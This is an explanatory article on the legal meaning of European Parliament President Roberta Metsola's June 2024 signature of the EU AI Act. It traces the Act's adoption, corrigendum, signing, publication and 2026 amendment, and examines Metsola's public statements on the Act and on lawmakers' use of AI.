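# Roberta Metsola and the signing of the EU AI Act in 2024

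## The AI Act and what the Parliament President's signature does in EU law

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state without national legislation. Roberta Metsola, the President of the European Parliament, signed it on Parliament's behalf in June 2024. The EU's treaties require this signature, but it did not decide whether the Act would pass, because Parliament and the Council, which make EU law together, had already approved the text.

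The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans some uses outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The high-risk category includes uses in critical infrastructure, education, employment and border management, and systems in it may enter the EU market only if they meet requirements such as risk assessment, record-keeping and human oversight. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements, such as labels on deepfakes, while minimal-risk systems such as spam filters have no further obligations. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots like ChatGPT, have separate rules, which are stricter for models powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. The European Parliament research briefing *Artificial intelligence act* calls the law the world's first binding "horizontal" regulation of AI, meaning that it applies across industries.

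### From the proposal to the vote of March 2024

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, then both had to approve the same text. The European Council, where EU heads of state or government meet, is a separate body and adopts no legislation. Member states take turns chairing the Council of the EU for six months each, and Belgium chaired it in the first half of 2024. Parliament's members elect a President for a two-and-a-half-year term to chair and represent Parliament. Metsola has held that office since January 2022.

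The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, and the Council agreed its general position in December 2022. Two parliamentary committees handled the bill jointly, each with a rapporteur to lead the work. Brando Benifei, an Italian from the Socialists and Democrats group, was rapporteur for the internal market committee, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the Renew group, for the civil liberties committee. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Talks with the Council opened that evening, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. They continued in trilogues, three-way meetings that include the Commission. The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023, according to the chronology that Maria Niestadt of Parliament's research service compiled for Parliament's *Artificial intelligence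 act* page.

Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council's approval was by then close to a formality, because its representative had committed in a letter of 2 February to approve Parliament's position. The resolution that members passed on 13 March, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), mentions this letter. It gave the President one task, which was to forward Parliament's position to the Council, the Commission and the national parliaments.

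Under Rule 74 of Parliament's Rules of Procedure (European Parliament, 2023, May edition), the rapporteur leads Parliament's negotiating team and the chair of the responsible committee presides over it. Each political group may add a "shadow" rapporteur to follow the file. The President has no seat on the team. Benifei and Tudorache therefore negotiated the AI Act for Parliament, and Metsola's signature does not show that she shaped its content.

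### Adoption, signature, publication

The AI Act followed the ordinary legislative procedure, set out in Article 294 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), one of the EU's founding treaties. The Commission submits a proposal, and Parliament adopts a position on it at first reading. Under paragraph 4, if the Council agrees, the act is "adopted in the wording which corresponds to the position of the European Parliament". If the Council disagrees, a second reading follows, and possibly a conciliation committee and a third reading, but the AI Act was adopted at first reading.

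The Act was therefore legally adopted when the Council approved it on 21 May 2024, more than three weeks before anyone signed it. The official record matches the treaty. *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*, the list of the Act's procedural steps on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, labels the Council's approval "adoption of the legislative act" and records the two Presidents' signature as a separate, later entry.

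Under Article 297(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, acts that Parliament and the Council adopt together under the ordinary legislative procedure "shall be signed" by the President of Parliament and the President of the Council. The acts must then be published in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. They enter into force on the date they specify or, if they specify none, on the twentieth day after publication. Under the same article, only the president of the institution that adopted the act signs acts passed under a special legislative procedure.

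Parliament's own rule on signing, Rule 79, is more detailed. The President signs together with the Secretary-General, Parliament's most senior official. Parliament's services must first finalise the text, and the signing may take place only "once it has been verified that all the procedures have been duly completed". The rule does not specify who verifies this. After the signing, the Secretaries-General of Parliament and the Council arrange publication.

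Rule 79 still had this wording, which dates from May 2023, when Metsola signed, although Parliament amended its Rules twice in the twelve months after that May. The first set of changes, in the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure* (2023), dealt with integrity and transparency and changed nothing between Rule 35a and Rule 123. The second was a much larger reform of 10 April 2024, which grew out of a working group set up on Metsola's own proposal (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). It also left Rule 79 alone. Of the 116 amendments in the committee report, one adds a new Rule 78a immediately before the rule on signing and the next concerns Rule 94, according to the text later published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2025). The reform took effect only on 16 July 2024, after the AI Act had been published in the Official Journal.

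According to the European Parliament's handbook on the procedure (2020), lawyer-linguists normally finalise a text before the plenary vote by checking that all its language versions are legally sound and consistent. They can do this after the vote in exceptional circumstances, but it takes longer and requires a corrigendum, a corrected version of the text Parliament has already voted on. The AI Act was an exception because the lawyer-linguists were still working on it when members voted in March, and Parliament said in its press release that a corrigendum would follow. Meeting the first condition in Rule 79, that the text be finalised, therefore took further work after the vote.

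The European Parliament, Council and Commission agreed on how acts are signed in their *Joint declaration on practical arrangements for the codecision procedure* (2007). Codecision is the old name for the ordinary legislative procedure. Under paragraph 46, an adopted text goes to the Presidents and Secretaries-General of the Parliament and the Council for signature. Paragraph 47 provides for the Presidents to sign together "as far as possible", at a monthly ceremony meant for signing important acts in front of the media. The signed text then goes to the Official Journal, normally within two months of adoption. The AI Act was published there on 12 July 2024, a little over a week before the two months ended.

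### A ceremony or a certificate?

The signature can be read as a ceremony with no legal weight, and there is some support for that reading. Parliament and the Council have both finished deciding before their Presidents sign, and Article 289 of the same treaty defines the ordinary procedure as joint adoption by the two institutions, without mentioning their Presidents. Parliament's page *Concluded and signed files* says the joint signing, a custom since 2003, is meant to "demonstrate" that the two lawmakers have formally adopted the acts on an equal footing. That wording suggests that the acts have already been adopted when the Presidents sign them.

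The signing is also routine. On 22 April 2024 the President told the plenary that she and the President of the Council would sign 11 acts that Wednesday. The European Parliament's *Ondertekening van volgens de gewone wetgevingsprocedure vastgestelde handelingen* (2024), the Dutch-language page of the debate record, contains her two-sentence announcement. The titles of the acts are in the minutes.

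But this reading conflates the optional ceremony with the required signatures. The institutions promised to hold joint ceremonies "as far as possible", but the treaty has no such qualification for the signatures themselves. Nor does a signing have to coincide with a plenary session. In July 2023 the President informed members that she had signed one act with the President of the Council since the mid-June session, according to the European Parliament's *Undertecknande av rättsakter som antagits i enlighet med det ordinarie lagstiftningsförfarandet* (2023), a page from the Swedish version of the record. Skipping the ceremony would not have affected the AI Act's legal force. Without the signatures, however, the Act would have been adopted but not binding, because Rule 79 and the 2007 declaration both put publication after signature, and under Article 297 a law cannot enter into force until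 it is published in the Official Journal.

The other reading, that the signature certifies a properly completed procedure, fits the texts better. It explains why Rule 79 puts verification before signing, why an official signs beside a politician, and why both institutions sign, since each can vouch only for its own half of the procedure. This reading is still an inference, because neither Article 297 nor Rule 79 contains the word "certify". A President with 11 acts to sign in one day is also presumably relying on checks that staff have already made.

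The President of Parliament's signature has more legal effect on the EU budget than on an ordinary law. In the European Parliament's *Definitive adoption of the EU's general budget for the financial year 2011* (2010), which he alone signed, Jerzy Buzek, then President, declared that the budget procedure "is complete" and that the budget "has been definitively adopted". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had held in 1986 that this kind of declaration gives the budget its binding force. For an ordinary law, Rule 62 requires the President to announce in Parliament that the act has been adopted, but under Article 294 the act is adopted when the Council approves it, and the announcement only reports this. Metsola's signature on the AI Act therefore attested to an adoption that was already complete and cleared the way for publication.

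### Whether a President may refuse to sign

Article 297 gives a President of Parliament no basis for refusing to sign a law they dislike. The wording is "shall be signed", and there is no procedure or list of grounds for withholding a signature. Article 294 sets out the ways a proposal can fail, and a President's objection is not among them. Parliament can reject the Council's position at second reading, the conciliation committee can miss its deadline, or either institution can fail to adopt the joint text at third reading.

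Parliament's Rules lead to the same conclusion. When Parliament wanted its President to exercise judgment, it wrote that power into the Rules. Rule 68, for example, gives the President discretion over which second-reading amendments are admissible, and that discretion "may not be questioned". Rule 79 gives the President no comparable discretion.

Refusal is easier to defend on the narrower ground that the checks found a real defect, for example that the Council had approved a different text from the one awaiting signature. The condition in Rule 79 would then not be met, and a President who refused to sign would be following the rule. Even then, refusal might not be the normal remedy. Under the 2007 declaration, Parliament and the Council correct clerical or obvious errors by common agreement.

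The texts do not cover the case in which the procedure is complete but the President refuses to sign. Article 297 sets no deadline for signing and names no substitute. The nearest ruling from the Court of Justice appears to be Case C-77/11, which arose from that same 2011 budget. The Council's President wrote to Buzek in November 2010 that both of them must sign the budget, and Buzek replied that he disagreed, according to the summary in the New Law Journal's *Council of the European Union v European Parliament* (2013). He went ahead without the second signature. The Council sued and lost, as Agence Europe reported in *Court reject's Council's 2011 budget adoption appeal* (2013). But that case concerned whether the treaty's separate article on the budget required a second signature at all. Article 297(1) expressly requires both signatures for an ordinary law, and the judgment does not settle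 what follows if one President declines. The article's wording strongly suggests a duty to sign, but neither the treaty nor the ruling goes further, so the question is best treated as open.

Rule 79 calls only for a check that the procedures are complete, and it gives Parliament's President no review of a law's content. The President's power is therefore much weaker than a head of state's veto, which can block a law or send it back because of its content. It is also narrower than the role of Germany's Federal President, who has no such political veto but, on the prevailing view, must check that a law is compatible with the constitution before signing it, as the Bundestag's *Materielles Prüfungsrecht des Bundespräsidenten* (2022) explains.

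## What official records show about adoption, signing and publication

### The corrigendum of April 2024

The text that Parliament approved in March 2024 still needed a corrigendum because EU legal experts had not translated or validated it, according to Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024). Parliament published the corrigendum on 16 April. It corrected wording, numbering and references, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024).

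Under Rule 241 of the November 2023 edition of its Rules of Procedure, Parliament can approve a corrigendum without a vote (European Parliament, 2023). The President seeks the agreement of any other institution that agreed the original text, then refers the draft to the responsible committee. If the committee is satisfied, it submits the corrigendum to Parliament for announcement at the next session. The corrigendum is then approved automatically unless a political group or enough individual members ask for a vote within 24 hours. The rule therefore gave Metsola's office only an administrative role in correcting the AI Act.

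The AI Act went through these steps in about a week. The two responsible committees scheduled a 15-minute joint meeting for 9.00 on 18 April. The corrigendum was the only substantive item on the European Parliament's *Ontwerpagenda* (2024), the Dutch version of the draft agenda. The next plenary session opened on Monday 22 April, and the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2024) for that day include an item headed "Corrigenda (Rule 241)". The heading does not name the AI Act, but the rule required the corrigendum to be announced at this session.

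Members raised no objection, and Agence Europe dated the approval to Wednesday 24 April. If the announcement was made on Monday, the 24 hours ended on Tuesday, so the correct date may be 23 April.

This was Parliament's last session before the June elections. Lawyer-linguists had not finished the texts of twenty other proposals in time, and the newly elected Parliament approved the corrigenda for these only on 17 September, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament approves legislative proposals under corrigenda procedure* (2024). They included the regulation on cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements. If the AI Act had been delayed in the same way, Metsola could not have signed it in June.

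### The Council's approval on 21 May

The corrected text went first to the Permanent Representatives Committee, where the member states' ambassadors prepare the ministers' decisions. In a note of 14 May, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Council of the EU's secretariat asked the ambassadors to put the Act on a ministers' agenda as an "A" item, which ministers normally adopt without debate. The ambassadors approved the text the next day.

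Ministers then adopted the Act on 21 May at a meeting in Brussels, rather than by written procedure, in which governments vote by correspondence. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2024) list the Act first among the legislative "A" items at that day's meeting of transport, telecommunications and energy ministers. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2024), dated the following day, also records the vote as taking place at that meeting, the Council's 4024th. So does the Council of the EU's *Monthly Summary of Council Acts* (2024), which lists written procedures under a separate heading.

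The vote was unanimous, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024). The minutes support this, since they record no vote against the AI Act but do record Hungary's votes against three of the four energy laws that ministers adopted from the same list. The treaty required only a qualified majority of member states.

Some governments still had reservations. In a long statement attached to the minutes, Austria objected to regulating police use of AI through a law about the market. It called the exceptions that let police use real-time biometric identification in public spaces "too far-reaching", and it wanted outright bans on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and identifying people from biometric data after the event. It also objected to the data protection rules for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised schemes in which companies can test AI systems.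 France welcomed the Act but asked for flexible implementation that would not hold back European innovation. It wanted the summaries that developers of general-purpose models must publish about their training data to follow a template that would protect both business secrets and copyright holders.

The Council of the EU approved the AI Act, as its press release of 21 May, *AI Act* (2024), states. Several reports wrongly credited the European Council, including Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) and Digital Watch's *European Council gives final approval to EU AI Act*. The European Council appears only once in the Council of the EU's *Timeline* on AI policy, in October 2020, when EU leaders invited the Commission to propose ways of increasing AI investment and to define high-risk AI systems.

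### Who signed on 13 June

EUR-Lex and the European Parliament's own summary of the Act both give 13 June 2024 as the date of signature, but neither names the people who signed. Three days earlier, Luca Bertuzzi (2024) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU’s AI rulebook to be published in July*, that Metsola and Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, would sign "this Thursday", which was 13 June. Because the report was published before the signing, it does not on its own prove who signed.

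The treaty requires the signature of Parliament's President, and Metsola held that office when the AI Act was signed on 13 June. The signing came four days after the polls closed in the election of 6 to 9 June, but the outgoing Parliament's term had not yet ended. The new members first met on 16 July, when they re-elected her President.

The evidence that Michel signed is a little weaker, because Belgium held the Council Presidency and more than one Belgian minister could have signed for the Council. He was an obvious choice, since digital policy was his portfolio, and he appears to have signed for the Council before. The legal database Better Regulation (2024) reproduces the closing lines of a different regulation, signed in Strasbourg on 28 February 2024, with "R. METSOLA" for Parliament and "M. MICHEL" for the Council.

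The printed initial is Mathieu Michel's, but the name is easy to misread as his brother Charles's, because Charles was President of the European Council at the time. In Article 297, "the President of the Council" means the Council of the EU, so a minister from the member state holding its Presidency signs. The President of the European Council does not sign laws of this kind.

Photographs are weaker evidence than a named record because Metsola signs many laws. An undated picture of her at a signing ceremony cannot be tied to the AI Act, and even one dated 13 June might show a different law. At least twelve other laws in the Council of the EU's summary for May 2024 bear that date, including a directive on the right to repair and the corporate sustainability directive.

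### Why the law bears the date 13 June

The Act's full title gives its date as 13 June 2024, although ministers approved it on 21 May, because a law made under the ordinary legislative procedure is dated by its signature. The interval between approval and signature varies, and for the AI Act it was 23 days. Ministers approved a group of asylum and migration laws on 14 May 2024, and those laws are dated the same day. Several money laundering laws approved on 30 May are dated 31 May.

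According to a footnote in the Council of the EU's summary, the difference arises because such acts "are only considered to have been adopted after signature" by the two Presidents and the two Secretaries-General. This explanation conflicts with the treaty. By the footnote's account, the AI Act formally became law on 13 June, and Metsola's signature was part of its adoption.

The footnote is weak authority for so large a claim, because the summary is for information only and includes a notice that only the Council's minutes are authentic. According to the minutes of 21 May, the Council approved Parliament's position and the act "has been adopted" under Article 294(4). The secretariat's note of 14 May also places adoption at the Council's approval and signature afterwards. The footnote is best read as explaining the date in the title, but it does show that the Council's own staff have described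 the signature as more than a formality.

Ministers approved the text as PE-CONS 24/24, but EUR-Lex lists the law under the first revision of that document. The change was probably routine, since many other laws in the Council's summary for May also have a revision number.

### Publication and entry into force

An EU official told Bertuzzi to expect "at least 20 working days" between signature and publication, because the Act was long and many other acts were waiting. The twentieth working day after the signing was Thursday 11 July, and the Official Journal published the Act on Friday 12 July.

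The publication dates of the twelve other laws signed the same day fit the official's explanation. The earliest, an amendment to the rules on crossing Schengen borders, came out on 20 June. Eight more came out before the AI Act, and three on gas, hydrogen and methane came out after it, on 15 July. The AI Act waited longer than most of the others, but there is no sign that anyone deliberately delayed it.

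The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the twentieth day after publication, according to the Council of the EU's timeline. This was later than most people had expected. In April, Agence Europe expected the Act would probably enter into force at the end of May. According to Bertuzzi, even the most conservative estimates in March had it entering into force by June, and the Commission had planned its preparations around June or July.

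The delay pushed back the dates when the Act's rules began to apply, because its waiting periods ran from entry into force. Bertuzzi gave the periods as six months for the bans, one year for the supervision system and the rules on general-purpose models, and two years for most other rules. High-risk AI used as a safety component of certain products had three years.

The Act's duties begin in stages on 2 February 2025, 2 August 2025, 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to EurLexa's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an unofficial copy of EUR-Lex data. Each date falls on the 2nd because the duties begin the day after the waiting period ends. The bans, for example, had a six-month wait that ended on 1 February 2025.

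### The amending regulation of 2026

The EU has since changed the text that the Presidents signed in 2024, including through a correction. The Council of the EU's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments*, dated 17 September 2025, is a corrigendum to the published Act, separate from Parliament's corrigendum of April 2024.

The larger change came with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on it on 7 May 2026, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to the Council's timeline. EUR-Lex lists it as signed on 8 July and published on 24 July. It was published nine days before 2 August, when the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would otherwise have begun to apply. The gap between signature and publication was 16 days, compared with 29 for the original Act.

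| Duties | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | Already applied |
| General-purpose models and supervision | 2 August 2025 | Already applied |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems embedded in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement is 16 months for stand-alone systems and a year for systems embedded in products. The first high-risk duties will therefore apply more than three years after 1 August 2024, so that date is a poor guide to when the Act's central requirements take effect.

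Besides introducing delays, the amending regulation banned AI practices that generate sexual or intimate content without consent, or child sexual abuse material. It gave national authorities until 2 December 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes. It allowed providers a grace period of three months, instead of the six first proposed, for measures that make artificially generated content identifiable. That period ended on 2 December 2026. The regulation also clarified when the Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on general-purpose models, and created a way to limit the Act's application where rules for products such as medical devices or toys already contain similar requirements.

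EUR-Lex does not list the signatories of the amending regulation. Metsola was still President of Parliament in July 2026, in a second term that runs until January 2027, and Article 297 again required the President's signature. She therefore very likely signed this law too, though this is inferred from her office, not from a record that names her.

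## What Metsola said in public about the Act

### No known remarks from the signing

A search found no statement or post by Metsola about the AI Act from 13 June 2024, the day she signed it. The European Parliament's photo archive has 21 pictures captioned "LEX signing ceremony in presence of Roberta METSOLA", but the captions do not record any remarks. She may still have spoken at a ceremony without anyone publishing a transcript.

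Metsola may well have had little to say on the day of the signing, since the political decisions had already been made. Her known earlier statements came when Parliament voted or negotiators reached a deal, and none is about the signing.

### The press conference of June 2023

Metsola made her fullest known remarks on the Act on 14 June 2023, a year before she signed it, when Parliament had just adopted its negotiating position. Two days earlier, IEU Monitoring (2023) had published a notice that she would join the two rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, at a press conference in Strasbourg immediately after the vote.

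The Bulgarian news agency Novinite published the longest English version of her remarks in *MEPs approved the first set of Regulations on Risk Management* (2023). She argued that lawmakers should use the opportunities innovation brings and could not stand still. She also said that AI needed clear and permanent limits, and that technology must, without compromise, advance "hand in hand with our fundamental rights and democratic values". Lawmakers, she said, would have to rethink the laws they pass now that access to AI was unlimited. She added that emotions, wills and judgments cannot be digitised. She concluded that this was about "Europe taking the lead and we're doing it our way - responsibly".

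Some of this wording is probably not exactly hers, though the general sense of the remarks is more reliable. According to Novinite, she announced that "the new age of control has already begun", which is odd in English and reads like a translation. The Bulgarian word for control can also mean checking or scrutiny, so she may have meant that lawmakers would watch AI more closely.

La Voce di New York carried the news agency ANSA's Italian account of the same press conference. In translation, Metsola said that Parliament had found a balanced, people-centred approach to legislation that would set a global standard for many years. She also said that the EU could be proud of its leading role and that "we made history". This record is also imperfect, since the Italian text uses the word for "legalisation" where it must mean "legislation".

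Metsola was describing Parliament's version of the Act when she called it balanced, and that version was stricter than the final law on at least one point. According to ANSA, Parliament wanted a total ban on real-time biometric recognition in public places. It had rejected an amendment from the European People's Party, Metsola's centre-right group, that would have allowed facial recognition cameras for national security or in cases of missing children. The law she later signed lets police use the technology in some circumstances.

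### A doubtful quotation from December 2023

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in December 2023 after about 37 hours of talks. The Anchorage Daily News reported that Metsola called the legislation "avant-garde" and "comprehensive" and said it would set the "global standard" for years to come. It also quoted her as saying that this was about "Europe taking the lead, and we'll do it our way responsibly". She had finished with almost the same sentence in June.

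A second report from the time of the deal has the same problem. NTD, an American outlet that took the story from The Epoch Times, quoted Metsola as calling the law "a balanced and human-centered approach" and saying it would "no doubt be setting the global standard for years to come". Both phrases match, in the same order, remarks that ANSA reported from Strasbourg six months earlier. They also appear in Novinite's summary of the June remarks. NTD did not state where or when she had spoken.

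Metsola may have repeated herself, as politicians often do. But NTD's version matches the earlier quotation so closely that a reporter probably mistook the old remark for a new one. It is safer to date the "balanced" remark to June 2023, when two outlets reported it the day she made it, and to treat its use in December as unconfirmed.

The date matters because the text changed between June and December. The December compromise allowed police to use real-time facial recognition to search for trafficking victims, prevent terrorist threats and track people suspected of serious crimes. If Metsola made the remark only in June, it is not evidence that she thought this compromise balanced. The June reports contain nothing similar to "avant-garde" or "comprehensive", so those words are the most likely to come from something she said about the deal itself.

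### The post of March 2024

When Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024, Metsola posted on X: "Proud of Europe's trailblazing #AIAct". She added that AI was already very much part of daily life and "now, it will be part of our legislation too". The Irish news site Gript quoted the post in English and named the platform, so this is the most reliably sourced of her statements on the Act from before the signing.

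ANSA's *European Parliament approves world's first AI law*, published the next day, quotes her as "proud" of an act "that combines leadership, innovation and the respect for fundamental rights". ANSA listed this among politicians' comments on X, so it may come from the same post. The English article calls her "he" and was probably a hurried translation from Italian. If so, her words may have been translated from English into Italian and back.

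### Leadership, a global standard and a balance

The claim of European leadership is correct if it means that the EU passed a general AI law before anyone else, but that does not show that Europe leads in AI itself. The Anchorage Daily News noted in December 2023 that research and development were already more advanced in the United States and Britain, and that people in European AI circles feared the law would widen the gap.

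Her second claim was a prediction that the Act would set a global standard. Tudorache made the same prediction. He told the same newspaper that he often heard from foreign legislators who were looking at the EU's approach while drafting their own bills. He concluded that the Act's drafters had "an extra duty of care" because others would copy them. In her reported remarks, Metsola treated the Act's influence abroad only as a reason for pride. There was evidence against the prediction at the time, since US senators had signalled that week that Washington would take a far lighter approach.

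Metsola's third claim, that the Act joins innovation with fundamental rights, was the most contested. Amnesty International found it "disappointing" that the EU had put the interests of industry and law enforcement ahead of human rights, according to ANSA. Italy's 5-Star Movement warned of barriers to entry that would discourage European innovation. Andreas Liebl, who runs a German centre for AI development, had predicted in December that some innovations would no longer be possible or affordable. In her reported remarks, Metsola did not explain how the Act balances innovation and rights.

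She was also vague about what the Act is meant to prevent. In June 2023 she spoke of limits and of rights that must not be compromised, but the reports do not quote her on discrimination, deepfakes, mass surveillance, lost jobs or the exceptions for police. The extracts are short, and she may have covered more at the press conference, but her quoted statements from all three occasions are similarly vague.

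The rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, were more specific in the European Parliament's press release of March 2024. Benifei credited Parliament with the bans on unacceptable AI practices and with protecting the rights of workers and citizens. He also said the new AI Office would help companies comply before the rules took effect. Tudorache said much work remained beyond the Act, because AI would force societies to rethink education, labour markets and "the way we conduct warfare".

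Mathieu Michel, the Belgian minister who very probably signed for the Council, sounded more like Metsola. In European Newsroom's *EU first in the world to tackle artificial intelligence with landmark regulation*, he called the Act's adoption "a significant milestone" and the law the first of its kind. He said it addressed a global technological challenge that also created opportunities for societies and economies. Benifei and Tudorache sounded different partly because they had spent months negotiating the text, while Metsola and Michel were speaking for whole institutions.

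### Doubts after the signing

Metsola's tone had changed by 31 October 2024, four and a half months after she signed the Act. She told a banking conference in Madrid that the "jury's still out on whether we found this balance" in regulating AI. Schickler (2024) reported the speech for Euronews in *‘Era of government stability is over,’ says EU Parliament President*.

Metsola asked whether something that was still growing, and was going to take over "the way the world works", could be regulated at all. She worried that the EU might have the first law of its kind and find that it stifled "innovation and creativity", in which case, she said, "we are restricting ourselves". She also called on the EU to "stop and take stock" of its legislative programme, and not only in finance and the economy.

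Schickler writes in his introduction that Metsola suggested Brussels might have got the law wrong, which is a little stronger than what he quotes. She did not call for repeal or name a provision she wanted to change, and she left open whether the balance was right. None of the Act's duties applied yet, so she could not draw on experience of the law in operation. Her audience of bankers may have affected what she stressed.

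Even so, her Madrid speech departed from her earlier remarks. In June 2023 she had said that Parliament had found a balanced approach, and in March 2024 that the Act combined innovation with rights, but in Madrid she questioned both claims. She also raised the most specific risk she is known to have mentioned in connection with the Act, a risk from regulation rather than from AI. Since she introduced it as "my concern", it is better evidence of her own opinion than a post congratulating Parliament on a vote.

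### The amendment of 2026

The Commission proposed changes to the Act on 19 November 2025, and they entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Metsola mentioned the changes in at least two speeches to the European Council.

Metsola gave the first speech before Parliament had adopted its position on simplifying AI rules. According to MaltaCEOs' *If Europe wants to lead we need to take risks*, she pointed to that coming position and to similar packages for chemicals and mid-sized companies. She argued that simplification had to produce measurable results and that Europe must be "ready – and able – to take risks", meaning the risks of acting boldly to compete rather than the dangers of AI.

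Metsola gave the second speech after the provisional agreement of 7 May 2026. The text is on her official website as the European Parliament's *Metsola to EU leaders*. In a passage on competitiveness, she listed what Parliament had delivered since the leaders last met, starting with the agreement on "simplifying rules on artificial intelligence", followed by agreements on mid-sized companies and defence. She said nothing else about AI in the speech.

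Metsola's account of the amendment was narrower than the European Parliament's. In the headline of its 16 June 2026 press release on the vote to approve the amendment, Parliament put the simplification measures beside a ban on "nudifier" apps, which generate fake nude images of people. It also stressed in the release that the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach would stay. Metsola mentioned neither the ban nor the postponement of the duties for high-risk systems.

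Her emphasis on simplification fits the worry she had expressed in Madrid, but it is weak evidence that she thought the original Act was a mistake. She was reporting Parliament's work to national leaders in a speech about competitiveness, where simplification was the obvious part to mention.

### AI in Parliament's own work

On 4 November 2026 Metsola spoke about members of Parliament using AI to write laws. Her remarks concerned how legislators should work, not what the AI Act should require of companies, so they do not show whether she thinks the Act is too strict or too lenient.

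Metsola told members that drafting an amendment with AI's help "cannot replace fundamentally the constructive debate with a colleague". Griera (2026) reported the remark for Politico in *Metsola tells MEPs not to rely on AI when drafting laws*, and Stanciuc (2026) drew on that reporting for a fuller account in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*. Metsola made the same argument about using AI for legal research, which in her view cannot replace the judgement that hard decisions need. She said elected members remain responsible for every decision.

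The warning arose from officials' concern about a sharp rise in amendments written with AI, some of which cited laws that do not exist. Alessandro Chiocchetti, Parliament's Secretary-General, told the same event that an AI tool had given a member wrong legal advice, which Parliament's lawyers needed two days to disprove. He accepted that AI could help staff sort through thousands of amendments, but said that drafting and reviewing laws must remain the members' job.

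Metsola also wanted the public to know when AI had contributed to Parliament's work, so that voters could hold lawmakers to account. Rules from 2024 already require Parliament's staff to label such work, but members do not have to disclose using AI for an amendment, a question or a speech. Chiocchetti said that new guidelines would soon go to Parliament's leadership. They would recommend being open about using AI, keeping sensitive files out of public tools and checking all work before it goes out. Parliament might have to amend its Rules of Procedure to make the guidelines binding on members, a process that would start in its constitutional affairs committee.
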